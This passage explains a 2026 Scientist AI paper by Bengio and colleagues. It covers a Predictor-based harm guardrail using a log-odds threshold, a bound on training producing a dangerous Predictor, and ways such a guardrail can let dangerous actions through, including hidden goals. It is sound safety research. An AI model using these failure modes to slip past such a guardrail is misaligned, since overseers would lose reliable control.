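Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper on the Scientist AI drops the requirement of exact inference. A neural network called the Predictor takes a question and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares it to a network of theories that people can query. A second model, the Explainer, suggests statements that might explain the case. The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are, and the system can average its answer over several sets of them.

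The guardrail asks the Predictor for the probability of harm if the system releases an output and if it withholds the output. It then calculates

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's answer, $c$ is the context and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. It withholds the output if $\Delta$ reaches a set limit. The comparison treats release and withholding as interventions, so it concerns what the output would cause.

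These probabilities approximate the posterior average, so this guardrail doesn't use the worst case. Suppose the patient's probability of serious harm is 0.001 without the drug. The average with the drug is 0.0056, which gives a $\Delta$ of 1.7. T's prediction of 0.9 would give a $\Delta$ of 9.1. With a limit of 2, the guardrail allows the drug, but one that used the highest plausible prediction would block it.

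A limit on the change in log-odds, $\Delta$, also behaves differently from a rejection threshold on the probability itself. An output that raises the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in a million has a $\Delta$ of 6.9, about the same as one that raises it from 1 to 90 per cent. A limit of 2 would block both but allow an output that raises the chance from 50 to 85 per cent.

### What replaces exact inference

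Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor is accurate by assuming that its estimates converge to the exact posterior as training continues. More precisely, they assume that the share of questions in use on which its error exceeds a threshold tends to zero, while the threshold itself also shrinks to zero. They then prove that confident mistakes become rare. For example, the share of questions on which the Predictor puts the probability of harm below 0.01 while the exact posterior puts it above 0.02 tends to zero, because every such mistake is an error of more than 0.01.

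They propose a safety margin for the errors that remain. If the error is at most 0.002 and the threshold is 0.01, the guardrail should accept only estimates below 0.008. This margin is less useful for catastrophes. In the earlier calculation for a million actions, the threshold was $5 \times 10^{-13}$, so an error of even one in a trillion would leave no estimate low enough to accept.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. Selection can make those questions matter far more than their rarity suggests. In the example with 1,000 actions, only about one estimate in 1,600 is below the threshold of 0.01, yet there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of these dangerous actions passes. Testing the Predictor on typical questions would give little warning of this risk.

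### The new safety bound

The paper's main theorem concerns the training process. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen amount over a whole period of use, compared with withholding every output. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities in this definition. The theorem then groups Predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss, and uses two quantities:

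- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

At every step of training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof averages over the bands. The dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the overall share is too. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly.

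Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, and so does not directly favour dangerous Predictors over equally accurate ones. They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, so the guardrail must wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If one Predictor in a hundred made each mistake, independently of the other mistakes, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all.

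The paper stresses that the theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters when a theory is missing. If one Predictor in 1,000 at some level of loss lacks the theory that would have flagged all these replies, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least one in 1,000, however many replies the harm takes. Losing a theory may also barely affect the loss, as the 0.005 nats for T suggest. The paper requires training to give real weight to questions about harm, which should make such gaps raise the loss more. But its appendix acknowledges that the rarity argument can fail if dangerous mistakes lie in directions where many Predictors have almost the same loss.

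Even a perfect Predictor might not be safe, because many small risks can add up. If the increases in log-odds added together, 100 outputs each just under a limit of 0.1 would multiply the odds of harm by about 20,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a guardrail with the exact posterior keeps the total risk within limits. Given this assumption and convergence to the posterior, a fallback argument in the appendix establishes safety in the limit of unlimited computation, without relying on $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$.

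| | Harm bound (2024–2025) | Scientist AI bound (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm estimate | Highest prediction of any plausible theory | Approximate posterior average |
| What the theorem limits | True probability of harm from each action | Probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor |
| Source of chance | The data | The training process |
| Standard for harm | The true theory | The exact posterior |
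| Inference | Exact | Approximate |

The newer theorem therefore doesn't correct the errors that would invalidate the older one. On the ward, the exact posterior average is 0.0056 even if T is true, so a Predictor that returned this figure and let the patient have the drug could still count as safe. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states that the argument covers the risk of the Predictor developing hidden goals. It does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor.

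### Tests and responses

Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones at the same level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it, since the search might have missed them.

LawZero was still preparing for such tests in the second half of 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which it called essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. In November, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. One published LawZero experiment found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect artificial disturbances to their internal activity, but it didn't test how well a model estimates harm.

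One response, *AI Safety* (September 2026), uses the Predictor as a guardrail but adds other safeguards around it. If an AI agent proposes a software patch, for instance, the Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Partially independent controls would then supplement its assessment. In the example with 1,000 actions, a second estimator with fully independent errors of the same size would let through about one in 1,600 of the dangerous actions that had passed the first. Controls that lack the same theories as the Predictor would stop far fewer of these actions.
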